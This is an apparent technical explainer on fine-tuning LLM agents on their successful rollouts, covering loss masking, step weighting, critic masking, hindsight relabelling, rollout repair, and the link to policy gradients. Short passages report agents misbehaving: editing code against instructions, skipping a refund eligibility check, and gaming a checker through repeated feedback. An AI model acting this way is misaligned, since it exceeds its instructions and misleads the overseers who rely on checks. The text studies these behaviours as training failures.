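PayPal's team used LoRA with rank 32. For each weight matrix W that it adapts, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with 32 columns and A with 32 rows, and uses W + (α/32)·BA in place of W. The team set α to 32, which makes the scaling factor 1. The adapters cover only the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the experts stay frozen. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 discourages the router from overloading a few experts.

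The learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁵ throughout. This is low for LoRA, where rates ten times higher are common, so the trained model probably stays fairly close to the original. Patel and colleagues used the same learning rate for their web agent, with an even smaller LoRA rank of 8. Training went through the data twice, so the model processed about 10,000 examples in the own-rollout run and about 16,000 in the teacher run.

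### One pass over the whole rollout

Separate pairs repeat a lot of text. The customer's first message appears in all three inputs of the shoe example, and the account service's reply appears in two. Many teams instead put the whole rollout through the model once and use a loss mask, which marks the tokens that the model should learn to produce. If z₁ … z_N are all the tokens of the rollout, and mᵢ is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for all others, the loss is:

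L(θ) = − Σᵢ mᵢ log π_θ(zᵢ | z₁ … zᵢ₋₁)

This gives the same total as the separate pairs, because a language model's prediction at each position depends only on the tokens before it. In the full rollout, the shoe listings come after the commerce request, so they can't affect its prediction. The tokens before the request are exactly those of x₂, so the probability of y₂ and its gradient are the same in both set-ups.

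Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, treat each turn of a coding agent as a training example with the preceding history as its input, and use masking to train on all the turns at once. NVIDIA's *Offline Training (SFT/DPO)*, a tutorial for turning rollouts into training data, likewise stores each filtered rollout as one complete conversation.

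Keeping a rollout whole saves more tokens as the rollout gets longer. If every step adds the same amount of text, cutting a rollout of n steps into pairs multiplies the number of tokens by (n + 1)/2. That is three times as many tokens for five steps, and about 40 times as many for 80, the maximum number of turns Lauffer and colleagues note coding agents can take.

If the mask wrongly marks tool results as targets, the model trains to write them itself, which for a search agent means hallucinating search results. The mask can also exclude some of the agent's own steps. For example, Lauffer and colleagues use rollouts that a weaker student model starts and a stronger expert finishes, and they compute the loss only on the expert's part.

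### When the history changes between steps

Training on step-level pairs is equivalent to training on masked rollouts only if each step's history is an exact continuation of the one before. Thinking Machines' guide *Sequence Extension Property in Multi-Turn RL* calls this the extension property. Rollouts from reasoning models often lack it, because the harness deletes earlier reasoning as the conversation goes on.

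Qwen, the Alibaba team that made PayPal's base model, recommends in its documentation for a related model that the history in multi-turn conversations include the model's final outputs but not its thinking. The chat template, a short program that converts a list of messages into the text the model reads, removes the thinking automatically. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), the template finds the most recent user message, ignoring tool results, then keeps all reasoning after it and deletes all reasoning before it.

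In the shoe example, all three steps follow a single customer message. The reasoning behind the account request is still in the history when the agent writes its final message, so one masked pass covers all three steps. If the customer then asks for something cheaper, the template deletes the reasoning from those steps. The history for the fourth step no longer continues the earlier text, so the rollout needs a second training sequence. This would affect most of PayPal's data, since about 60% of conversations on the held-out scenarios had three or more turns.

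Suppose a team runs a finished five-turn conversation through the template once and trains on everything the agent wrote. The template deletes the reasoning from the first four turns, so their targets contain only tool calls and messages. This trains the model to act without reasoning in those turns, and it produces no error message.

*Thinking history*, in the documentation of Fireworks, another training service, describes the usual solution, which it calls unrolling. The service makes one training example per user turn, so each response is the current one in exactly one example, where it keeps its reasoning. This repeats some text, but less than making one example per step would.

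The other solution is to keep all the reasoning during both training and deployment. Thinking Machines points out that the history then grows faster and may reach the model's context limit sooner. It also describes a compromise that deletes old reasoning only every few turns, so a new training sequence starts only at those deletions.

Recent models increasingly keep their reasoning from earlier turns. For agent tasks, Alibaba Cloud recommends the Qwen3.6-Plus option that preserves earlier thinking, because it can make decisions more consistent and reduce repeated reasoning. According to Fireworks, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.8 27B keep earlier reasoning by default, and DeepSeek V4 does so whenever the training example includes tools. Even when the reasoning is kept, Fireworks still needs one example per user turn for GLM 5.1, because the template can rewrite the markers around an earlier response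 once a new message arrives.

Fireworks advises developers to train with the same setting they will use in deployment. A model trained with all its old reasoning in view and deployed without it will be in a situation its training never covered.

Chuang and colleagues don't specify whether their targets include reasoning. Their base model always reasons before it answers, and training it on tool calls alone would push it to stop reasoning. The omission matters most for the teacher data, because OpenAI releases only summaries of GPT-5's reasoning, so only the agent's own rollouts could include full reasoning. If the two datasets differ in this way, some of the difference in results may come from the reasoning rather than the quality of the teacher's actions.

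A smaller mismatch can arise because a harness usually converts the model's output into a structured tool call, then back into text for the next step. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* warns that the resulting text sometimes has different tokens from the original. In reinforcement learning, this can make the gradient unreliable because it is computed on a sequence the model never produced. It probably does little harm in own-rollout RFT, where the loss doesn't use the model's sampling probabilities and the model just trains on a near-copy of its own output.

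### Shortened and summarised histories

Some agents don't use the full history. Patel and colleagues' web agent receives the goal, the current web page and its previous action, and writes the next action. Their training pairs have the same form, (goal, observation, previous action) → action, and their loss is the one given above with this shorter input. Web pages can be very long, so keeping every page the agent has visited would soon exceed the model's context limit. The drawback is that a price the agent found three pages ago is missing from both its current input and the training example.

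Between these extremes, a team can keep the last few observations and responses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) train on separate steps in *STEP*, a reinforcement-learning method for agents that operate computers and phones through screenshots. They count it as an advantage of this approach that they can choose how many past screenshots and how many past responses go into each example.

*WebResearcher* (Qiao, Chen et al., 2025) replaces the history with a report of everything the agent has found so far. In each round, the agent writes its reasoning, an updated report and its next action. The next round starts with only the question, that report, the last action and the tool's reply. This keeps the input short on one web-browsing benchmark where the agent averaged 61 rounds per question.

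The training set consists of runs whose final answer matched the reference exactly, with each round as a separate example. The rounds can't be combined into a single masked pass because each round's input is a newly assembled text. The target includes the report, so the model is also trained to summarise. A summary that drops an important fact harms every later round.

Qiao and colleagues also trained an agent that keeps its full history on the summary-based data. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, rose from 18.7% to 25.4%, a large gain despite the mismatch between the training format and the agent's own. The agent that both trained and worked with summaries reached 28.8%. Qiao and colleagues attribute the remaining 3.4 points to the advantages of working from summaries, but the mismatch could plausibly account for some of it. Training the full-history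 agent on full-history versions of the same runs would have helped separate the two effects.

### How much each step counts

Weighting every pair equally gives a rollout with ten steps twice the influence of one with five, while weighting every token equally favors long outputs. If the account request in the shoe example is 40 tokens long, the commerce request 80 and the final message 360, equal weight per token gives the message 75% of the weight in the loss and the account request 8%, although a wrong account request would ruin the answer. Equal weight per pair gives each step a third. If the targets include reasoning, it may well be longer than the actions and get most of the weight when tokens count equally.

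Kolekar, Genc and colleagues (2026), in *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL*, trained an Amazon agent that answers advertisers' questions by calling business-data services. They divide the loss by the number of trained tokens so that long rollouts full of tool calls don't dominate. This works if each rollout's loss is divided by its own token count. Dividing a whole batch's loss by the batch's total would leave the long rollouts with as large a share as before.

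Giving every rollout equal weight isn't always an improvement, because the success filter has already reduced the share of long ones. On PayPal's held-out scenarios, about 25% of conversations had five or more turns, but at the untrained agent's success rates, these would make up only 16% of the successes. If the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of turns, and short, medium and long conversations typically have 1.5, 3.5 and 6 turns, long conversations would supply about a third of the pairs. Cutting rollouts into pairs thus more than offsets the filter's bias against long conversations, and normalising by rollout would bring that bias back.

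Giving long rollouts more weight is harmful when many of their steps are unproductive. Lauffer and colleagues found that open-source coding agents tend to get stuck in loops, usually reading a file in small chunks over many actions. Some of these runs still end with a fix that passes every test, so they contribute many nearly identical training targets, which can severely degrade the model. Lauffer and colleagues removed any rollout in which the agent took exactly the same action three times in a row or used a file-reading command 20 or more times in a row. NVIDIA's tutorial has a cruder example filter that drops all rollouts with more than 15 turns, including those for tasks that need that many.

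Patel and colleagues balanced their data by each step's position in the run. Every run has one first step and one last step but may have many middle steps, so a random sample of steps would contain few examples of how to finish. They describe sampling equal numbers of first, middle and last steps, but their published algorithm takes twice as many middle steps as first or last ones. With 58 accepted runs, it would give at most 232 examples, a quarter of them last steps.

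Balancing by position worsened the effect of the filter's errors. Of the 58 runs, 33 had actually failed, so more than half of the last steps came from failed runs. A web agent states its answer in the last step, which is the step most likely to be wrong in a failed run, so the balancing gave extra weight to the examples with the most errors. The same balancing would be much safer with a reliable filter.

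Chen and colleagues weight rollouts by task difficulty, giving every step of a successful rollout the weight 1 − s, where s is the agent's recent success rate on that task. With ten attempts per task, an easy task with nine successes has nine rollouts of weight 0.1, and a hard task with one success has one rollout of weight 0.9. Both total 0.9, so the easy task no longer dominates. A task with a 50% success rate gets the most total weight, 2.5, from five rollouts of weight 0.5. Chen and colleagues built the method for reinforcement learning, but the same weights would work in the loss above. However, false successes are most common on hard tasks, so with an unreliable judge the largest weights would go to the least trustworthy rollouts.

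### What the pairs leave out

The steps within a rollout normally all get the same credit, however the rollouts are weighted relative to each other. Suppose an agent searches for women's shoes by mistake, notices, and searches correctly. The customer gets the right answer, the judge passes the run, and the mistaken search becomes a training target with as much weight as the correction. Some methods use a critic, a separate model that marks bad steps so that training can skip them.

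The filter makes the opposite error with failed runs, discarding every step, including the good ones. Chen and colleagues compared 100 failed computer-use runs with successful ones by hand. In 78 of the failed runs, they found sequences of steps that also appeared in successful runs, and they judged 38.56% of all the steps to be valid.

The pairs also don't compare the target with alternatives. Raising the target's probability lowers the total probability of all other outputs, whether they are serious mistakes or equally good alternatives. In the shoe example, training on the account request makes the model less likely to search for shoes first, even though there is no evidence that searching first would have been worse. Only other rollouts in the dataset can correct this.

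Every history in the training set comes from a run that ended well. Suppose the account service sometimes returns an error and the agent never recovers from it. The filter rejects every run with that error, so the error never appears in the training inputs, and the agent's response to it can change only as a side effect of training on other situations. Sampling more attempts helps only if the agent occasionally recovers, because a single recovery that passes the filter provides an input containing the error and a good response as the target.

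A teacher's rollouts may include such recoveries, but they train the student to continue from the teacher's previous steps, and once deployed it has to continue from its own. Lauffer and colleagues found that the runs of student and expert coding agents become less alike as they go on. The teacher's examples therefore resemble the student's situation least in the last steps of a long task.

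## Dropping bad steps and using failed rollouts

The success filter keeps or discards whole rollouts, so bad steps from successful runs get into the training data and good steps from failed runs stay out. Slinko and colleagues describe a coding agent that fixed a bug but also opened an unrelated file and, against its instructions, began editing code before reproducing the problem. Ordinary fine-tuning on successes would train on both steps. They also reviewed 20 failed rollouts by hand and judged at most 24% of the steps to be mistakes. The rest was mostly competent work, such as exploring the code.

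Discarding failed rollouts wastes more data as tasks get harder. In SWE-smith, 61% of the roughly 25,000 coding rollouts by a teacher model failed. In a travel-planning benchmark described below, fewer than one rollout in 200 was fully correct.

### Masking the harmful steps

Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, the method Slinko and colleagues propose, changes very little in the usual recipe. A critic LLM reads each failed rollout and labels its steps. Harmful steps stay in the history that the model reads, but they carry no loss. With a weight wₛ of 0 for harmful steps and 1 for all others, the loss over step-level pairs becomes:

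L(θ) = − Σₛ wₛ log π_θ(yₛ | xₛ)

The sum now also includes failed rollouts, and every step of the successful ones keeps a weight of 1. A team that already uses a loss mask only has to set more of its entries to 0.

Slinko and colleagues considered cutting each rollout off at its first mistake, which loses everything after it, and deleting the mistakes, which creates histories that never happened. For example, if an agent's wrong edit is deleted, the next test result no longer matches the code. Masking keeps the real history, so if the agent later repairs its error, the model trains on the repair with the error in context. Such examples are scarce in data made only of successes.

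To test the method, Slinko and colleagues sampled 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed rollouts from SWE-smith and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on different combinations of them. The critic was Claude Sonnet 4, which cost $660 for 5,000 rollouts. They did not tell it which rollouts had passed. It marked 7.1% of the steps in failed rollouts and 4.1% of those in successful ones as harmful. They then ran each trained model seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks.

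| Training data | Average share of tasks solved | Share solved at least once in seven runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.0% | not reported |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| 5,000 failures, masked | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, failures masked | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, both masked | 29.4% | 41.2% |

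Training on failed rollouts alone, with nothing masked, produced about 90% of the gain from training on successful ones (21.5 points versus 23.9). Slinko and colleagues explain that a student learns the teacher's better reasoning and tool use whether or not the rollout succeeds, but learns a bias towards actions that lead to success only if the rollouts are filtered. In own-rollout RFT there is no better teacher to learn from, so masked failures would probably help much less, though this experiment didn't test that.

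The improvement over training on successes alone is 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), about as large as the 1.1-point average difference between two models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The results from repeated training are more reassuring. Three models trained on unmasked failures scored 27.7%, 28.8% and 29.1%, and two trained on masked failures scored 29.5% and 29.8%. Both masked models beat all three unmasked ones, which would happen by chance one time in ten. JetBrains' blog post compares the masked average with the lowest of the three unmasked runs, which makes the gain look like two points when it is closer to one.

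Adding masked failures made the model solve tasks more consistently, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in seven tries stayed at 45.8% (last column of the table).

For a team with a large stock of rollouts, comparing masked failures with additional successes would matter more. SWE-smith contains roughly 9,750 successes, and the experiment used 5,000. Adding the other 4,750 might have helped as much as adding 5,000 masked failures, without requiring a critic.

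### What the critic misses

Slinko and colleagues checked the critic against 444 steps they had labelled by hand. It labelled 58.6% of them correctly. It found only 28% of the harmful steps, and about 40% of the steps it labelled harmful were not harmful.

If 240 of every 1,000 steps in failed rollouts are harmful, the upper end of the hand count, a critic with these error rates would mask about 112 steps, 68 of them harmful. The other 172 harmful steps would make up about 19% of the remaining steps, down from 24%. It is a little surprising that such a small reduction has any effect. The critic may catch the most damaging mistakes first, but the labels don't record how bad each step was.

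Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "harmful." The critic's prompt has it imagine the shortest correct path and mark departures from it, and lists opening irrelevant files as harmful. In JetBrains's worked example, opening an unrelated file is only unnecessary, so that step would still contribute to the training loss.

Masking steps in the successful rollouts as well lowered the score to 29.4%, below training on successes alone. Slinko and colleagues do not explain the drop. The critic compares every step with an ideal path, so it could well have masked exploration that turned out to be needed. But it masked only 4.1% of the steps, so some of the drop may be training noise. Leaving successes unmasked looks safer for coding tasks, where tests have already confirmed the result. The case for masking them is stronger when an LLM judge filters the rollouts, as at PayPal,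 and lets in more false successes.

### Judging a step by what follows it

Some methods replace the critic's opinion with an experiment, restarting the agent from the middle of a rollout to see how often it succeeds from there. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, used this to compute a process reward, a score for a single step instead of the whole run. After step t, a fixed copy of the agent continues the task N times, and the step's reward is the average final result:

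r(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ R(continuation i)

With N = 5 and a pass/fail result, a step scores 0.8 if the agent succeeds four times out of five after it. Xiong and colleagues had the agent follow an expert's rollout up to some point and then act on its own. If the agent's action scored clearly worse than the expert's and its run ended worse, the two continuations became a training pair. They combined ordinary fine-tuning on successes with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on these pairs to make the better continuation more probable relative to the worse one.

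Across benchmarks for shopping, database queries and household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 69.4 out of 100, compared with 62.3 when it was trained on successful runs by experts and by the model itself. Ordinary fine-tuning was still essential, since the score on the database tasks fell from 61.3 to 31.7 without it.

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the sampled rewards agreed with a hand-written scoring rule about which of two actions was better up to 82% of the time. That check used only pairs whose rewards differed by at least 0.35. Training accepted differences as small as 0.01, so the training pairs were probably less accurate. The reward also depends on what this particular agent can do after a step, so a step that correctly looks up information gets a low score if the agent never manages to use it.

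In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) started a weak agent partway through a stronger model's failed attempts. GPT-4 completed only about 35% of their WebShop training tasks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on those successes, and then on its own successes, still failed about half of the tasks GPT-4 had failed. It had not learned to look at the next page of results, and bought something even when the first page held nothing within budget. In many of these tasks, GPT-4 did try the next page but failed for other reasons.

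The method, Exploring Expert Failures (EEF), works as follows:

1. In each round, the agent attempts every training task from the start.
2. It also starts from five evenly spaced points inside each expert rollout.
3. If it succeeds from one of these points, the expert's steps up to there plus the agent's own continuation form a complete solution, and training uses it. Where several solutions exist, the method takes the one with the fewest expert steps.
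4. If the agent succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between. When a later restart succeeds, training uses only the steps after the mistake, so the agent learns the recovery and not the error.

With GPT-4's rollouts, the EEF agent completed 58.4% of WebShop test tasks. Training only on successes, with the same number of attempts per task, gave 53.6%, and GPT-4 itself scored 35.6%. Adding rollouts by the weaker GPT-3.5 raised EEF to 62.0%, but also increased the attempts per task from six to 11. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, EEF scored 68.5%, against 62.5% for training only on successes. Training on failures without sorting them lowered performance. A model trained on all of GPT-4's WebShop rollouts scored 37.2%, compared with 46.4% for one trained only on the successes.

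EEF can credit the expert's steps when the agent was just lucky. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of success from every point in a rollout, so the expert's steps make no difference. The agent will still fail from the start and succeed from at least one of the five other points 58% of the time. The expert's steps before that point then enter the training data as if they had helped. EEF also credits those steps together, without checking each one. If the only successful restart comes after a wrong click and its correction, the solution to the whole task includes the wrong click as a training target.

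All of this requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. That should be easy in a simulation like PayPal's, where the state is a text record. A team with a live backend would need to save and restore its databases.

### Giving a failed rollout a goal it achieved

Hindsight relabelling keeps the agent's steps and changes the task. The idea comes from robotics, where a robot that pushes a block to the wrong spot has still shown how to push a block to that spot.

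*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to LLM agents as Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL). In one example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent had to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It failed, but along the way it put a mug in the fridge. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reads the rollout and lists every goal the agent achieved. The steps up to the moment the mug went into the fridge become a successful example of "put a mug in the fridge". The same model then marks which actions served the new goal, and only those count towards the loss.

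Easy goals turn up by accident far more often than hard ones, so HSL samples the relabelled examples with a weight that favours longer and more direct solutions:

w = (n/T)^0.8 · n

Here T is the number of actions in the example and n is the number that served the goal. An example with five useful actions out of five gets a weight of 5, and one with five out of twenty gets about 1.65.

After training on expert demonstrations, the agent, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 79.5% on ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms and 75.9% in new rooms. With HSL it scored 93.6% and 96.3%. Fine-tuning on its own successes without relabelling gave 69.1% and 57.5%, worse than training on the demonstrations alone. On WebShop, where a run can achieve only one goal, HSL raised the score from 62.6 to 66.5.

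Much of HSL's benefit on ALFWorld came from successful rollouts. When the researchers relabelled only failed rollouts, and only with the last goal achieved, the scores on the full training set were 75.7% and 70.2%, no better than without HSL. An agent that often succeeds produces few failures to relabel, but its successes can still be relabelled with other goals it met along the way.

Masking mattered far more here than in the coding experiment. With 800 demonstrations, the agent scored 62.9% in familiar rooms without HSL, 85.0% with it, and 62.9% with HSL but no mask. That makes sense, because a relabelled run can consist largely of wandering that served some other goal, whereas the JetBrains critic masked about one step in fourteen.

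Relabelling introduces wrong labels. Li, Wu and colleagues checked 200 relabelled examples by hand and found 20 wrong. In one, the agent cooled a tomato using the fridge and stopped, but the relabelling model recorded "put a cool tomato in fridge" as achieved. Training on this example teaches the agent to stop one step early. The weighting also didn't fully correct the mix of goals. With 800 demonstrations, the agent completed every task that involved putting one object somewhere, but only about 55% of those that involved examining an object under a lamp, which it rarely did by accident.

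HSL works from a fixed list of possible goals, such as heating, cleaning or moving an object, but real users' requests don't come from such a list. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) has an LLM write a new request in plain language, and a second LLM from a different developer has to agree that the rollout satisfies it. The method was applied to 3,000 failed and 500 successful WebArena rollouts by GPT-3.5. The two models accepted new requests for 2,144 of the failures, at a total cost of $2.98.

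A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 17.8% of 200 held-out tasks after training on the 500 successes and 26.5% after training on the relabelled failures as well. Part of the gain came from an added DPO stage, without which the model scored 24.0%. Part also came from having more training data, since the model still reached 20.4% when Ding paired the failed rollouts with random requests.

Human raters found 2.9% of the accepted requests invalid, down from 5.9% with a single judge and no weighting for the severity of the failure. The true rate may be higher, because one of the two examples Ding chose to illustrate the method looks wrong. The original task was to list a software project's open issues that nobody had updated for 30 days, with their labels. The agent found 11 open issues, saw that 8 had recent updates, and replied that there were no stale issues, apparently missing three. The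 new request asks for a list of all open issues with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it with high confidence, since the agent had retrieved that information. But its reply was still that there were no stale issues, which doesn't answer the new request.

Relabelling also suits some agents better than others. In ALFWorld the goal appears once, at the start, so only that statement needs changing. In a customer-service conversation the customer keeps referring to what he wants, so a new goal would contradict his later messages unless someone rewrote those too. Relabelling can't fix an action that is wrong whatever the goal, such as giving a refund without checking eligibility. Li, Wu and colleagues warn that goals an agent reaches by accident may be of little value to users, or even malicious.

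### Repairing the rollout

Very hard tasks may yield almost no successes to train on. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *TRIP-Bench*, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips across several cities while the customer keeps changing his requirements. To get training data, they ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on about 120,000 tasks, but only about 500 rollouts (0.4%) were fully correct.

Many of the failed rollouts had used the tools sensibly but then produced a plan that broke some rule. Shen and colleagues kept the tool calls and their results, gave the model feedback on the errors, and let it try again, for up to three rounds. About 9,000 rollouts then passed the evaluation, 18 times as many as before. To limit "potential hacking risks", they used only the roughly 3,000 that got full marks for reasoning and planning.

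The worry is justified, because a model that gets three rounds of feedback from the checker can adjust its plan until it passes without working out why the plan was wrong. The finished rollout then shows a correct plan that the information in the history may not fully justify. The student learns to write such a plan at the first attempt, but after deployment it won't have the feedback that produced it. The answer hints in Zelikman and colleagues' *STaR* carry a similar risk. Keeping the tool calls fixed also limits the repair. If the agent never looked up a museum's opening hours, no honest rewrite of its plan can get them right.

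Shen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the repaired rollouts and a general set of tool-use data. Its score on the easy tasks rose from 0% to 32% under a lenient standard that allows a few broken rules, and from 0% to 3% under a strict one. They didn't train a model on the 500 original successes for comparison, so we don't know how much the repair contributed.

A mistake can also be corrected during the rollout, so that the record contains both the mistake and the correction. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this with STeP in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*. (STeP is a different method from STEP, the reinforcement-learning method for computer-use agents.) They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on half of a set of expert rollouts. It then attempted the remaining tasks while a larger model,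 Qwen1.5-110B, checked each action. In one WebShop run, the customer wanted a beige bath brush and the agent selected green. The larger model wrote a first-person reflection, as if the agent had noticed its own error, and selected beige. The run continued from there and succeeded.

This produced 708 successful runs with reflections. In training, the wrong steps stayed in the history but didn't count toward the loss, while the reflections and corrections were targets. The final model earned an average reward of 0.672 on three benchmarks, compared with 0.636 for one trained on all the expert rollouts, and needed less data. The gain was smaller for other models. A Mistral model improved from 0.583 to 0.589 on average, but its reward on the science tasks fell from 0.661 to 0.571.

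Masking the wrong steps barely raised the average score (0.672, against 0.665 without masking). On household tasks in familiar rooms, the model trained without masking did better, scoring 0.816 against 0.716. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that these tasks may tolerate wrong actions, so the model trained without masking explores more.

STeP can introduce its own errors because it relies on the larger model's judgement. If that model mistakes a correct action for an error, the action is dropped from the training targets, and the agent learns to treat it as a mistake and do something else. If the run still succeeds, the success filter keeps it. Partly for this reason, Chen, Xu and colleagues left out runs with many flagged errors, and they acknowledge that the reflections in the remaining runs are not always appropriate.

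## What fine-tuning on successes optimises

Masking, relabelling and repair change the examples that an agent imitates. The plain recipe keeps every accepted rollout unchanged. In that case, a short derivation connects imitation to the agent's success rate. Such derivations have been scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes rejection sampling as one of the most used and least documented methods in its field, with no standard explanation of why it works so well.

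### The agent's own distribution, restricted to successes

Suppose an agent attempts one task many times and succeeds in a share p of the runs. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting agent produces rollout y, and let v(y) equal 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the success filter makes no mistakes, the kept rollouts follow the distribution

q(y) = π₀(y) · v(y) / p

Failures drop to probability zero, and every success becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/p.

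Suppose an agent can complete a task in two ways. It succeeds by route A in 30% of its runs and by route B in 10%, and the other 60% fail. The success rate p is then 0.4, and the accepted data are 75% A and 25% B. The filter keeps this 3:1 ratio even if B is much quicker for the customer, because it only checks whether each run succeeded.

Ten runs produce three A successes and one B success on average, but 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) they produce no B success. If each of PayPal's 157 training scenarios had a route like B, about 55 of them would have no example of it after ten runs each.

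*Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) proves that, of all distributions containing only successes, q is the closest to the agent's own distribution, π₀. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖π₀), which is the average of log(q/π₀) over rollouts drawn from q. Here it equals log(1/p), or 0.92 for the two-route task. An agent with a high success rate therefore has to change very little to match its own successes.

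The same reasoning works for a single step. After a history h, action a appears in the accepted data with probability

q(a | h) = π₀(a | h) · (chance of success after a) / (chance of success before choosing)

For the refund agent that skips the eligibility check half the time, this gives the 47% share of accepted runs that skip it. If the agent imitated those runs perfectly and the team repeated the procedure, the odds of skipping would fall by a tenth each round, because one customer in ten is ineligible. After ten rounds, the agent would still skip the check 26% of the time.

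### The first gradient step

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to raise the log-probability of the kept rollouts. A rollout's probability is the product of the agent's probabilities for its outputs and the environment's probabilities for its replies. Only the agent's probabilities depend on θ, so raising a rollout's log-probability is the same as training on its step-level pairs, provided every target token has equal weight in the loss.

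The success rate p is the sum of π_θ(y) over all successful rollouts. Since ∇π_θ(y) = π_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y), it follows that

∇ log p = ∇p / p = Σ_y [π_θ(y) · v(y) / p] · ∇ log π_θ(y)

At the starting weights, the expression in square brackets is q(y), so the right-hand side is the average over kept rollouts of the gradient that fine-tuning computes. The first step on a task's successes therefore follows, on average, the gradient of log p, although the loss has no term for success. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this gradient estimate is unbiased if the agent keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of correct answers.

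The derivation also implies that training on successes doesn't, on average, change incidental details. Suppose the agent ends 40% of its runs with a particular polite phrase that has no effect on success. The phrase will also appear in about 40% of the accepted runs, so the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely cancel out. Training on the single shoe rollout makes the model more likely to ask for promotions, but over many of its own rollouts that effect averages out to zero unless asking for promotions affects success.

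### Pooled rollouts and equal weight per task

Most training sets cover many tasks, and the objective depends on how the team combines them. If the agent attempts every task K times and all successes go into one pool, a task contributes K·p successes on average. Each one has an average gradient of ∇p/p, so the task's total is K·∇p, and the whole pool gives

K · Σ_tasks ∇p

This is the policy gradient on the average success rate, which the 1992 reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE follows when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the team instead gives every task the same total weight, regardless of how many successes it has, each task contributes ∇log p.

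Davis and Recht describe several algorithms as raising the average of h(p) over tasks, where h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. For REINFORCE, h(p) is p. For rejection sampling with equal weight per question, it is close to log p. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. For large groups, its h(p) is close to the arcsine of √p.

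In practice, the methods differ in how strongly they update on easy and difficult tasks. The table shows the size of the gradient on each task's log-odds of success, in a simple model where that is the task's only adjustable score.

| Current success rate | Pooled successes, or REINFORCE | Equal weight per task (log p) | GRPO (2 · arcsine of √p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
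| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Pooling favours easy tasks less than you would expect from the rollout counts. A task with nine successes in ten attempts supplies nine times as many successful rollouts as a task with one, but each rollout changes the agent only a ninth as much, because the agent already succeeds on most attempts. In this simple model, the two effects cancel exactly at the first training step. Weighting tasks equally gives the 10% task an update ten times as large as pooling does.

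Equal weighting can't give very hard tasks the full weight of 1/p, because a small sample often has no successes. With M attempts per task, Davis and Recht's exact formula implies that the weight on ∇p is (1 − (1 − p)ᴹ)/p, which never exceeds M. For a task with a 1% success rate and ten attempts, the weight is about 9.6, not 100. A cap on successes, such as the two per task that Pan and colleagues allowed, falls between pooling and equal weighting. Easy tasks nearly always reach the cap, so they count equally, while hard tasks rarely reach it and count as they would under pooling. Chuang and colleagues mention no cap, so PayPal's objective is probably close to the average success rate.

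A task that the agent never solves adds nothing under any of these weightings, and Davis and Recht stress that no refinement of policy gradient changes this. More attempts help when p is small but not zero. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses each mathematics problem's acceptance rate and gradient size to decide how many answers to sample for it. Training converged two to four times faster than when every problem got the same number of samples.

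Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these choices of h to plain p. With only one task, their gradients all point in the same direction, and a flexible enough model would reach the same optimum under each, solving every task every time. They compare the choice to picking between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one depends on the problem. The choice matters most when training stops early or when a small adapter can't learn all the tasks well, and both may well apply to PayPal's short LoRA run.

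### The link with PPO

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, commonly serves to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward. With a pass/fail reward, this multiplies the probability of every success by e^(1/β) and then rescales. In the two-route task, the success rate would rise from 40% to 83% for β = 0.5 and to 99% for β = 0.2, with A still three times as common as B. As β approaches zero, the distribution becomes q. In the limit of a vanishing penalty, then, penalised reinforcement learning and rejection sampling have the same target.

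PayPal's paper cites *Rejection Sampling Based Fine Tuning Secretly Performs PPO* (Anil, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2025) as its source for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A fuller paper by an overlapping team, *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025), proves that accepted samples follow the exact solution of the penalised problem above, with the original reward replaced by β times the logarithm of the acceptance probability.

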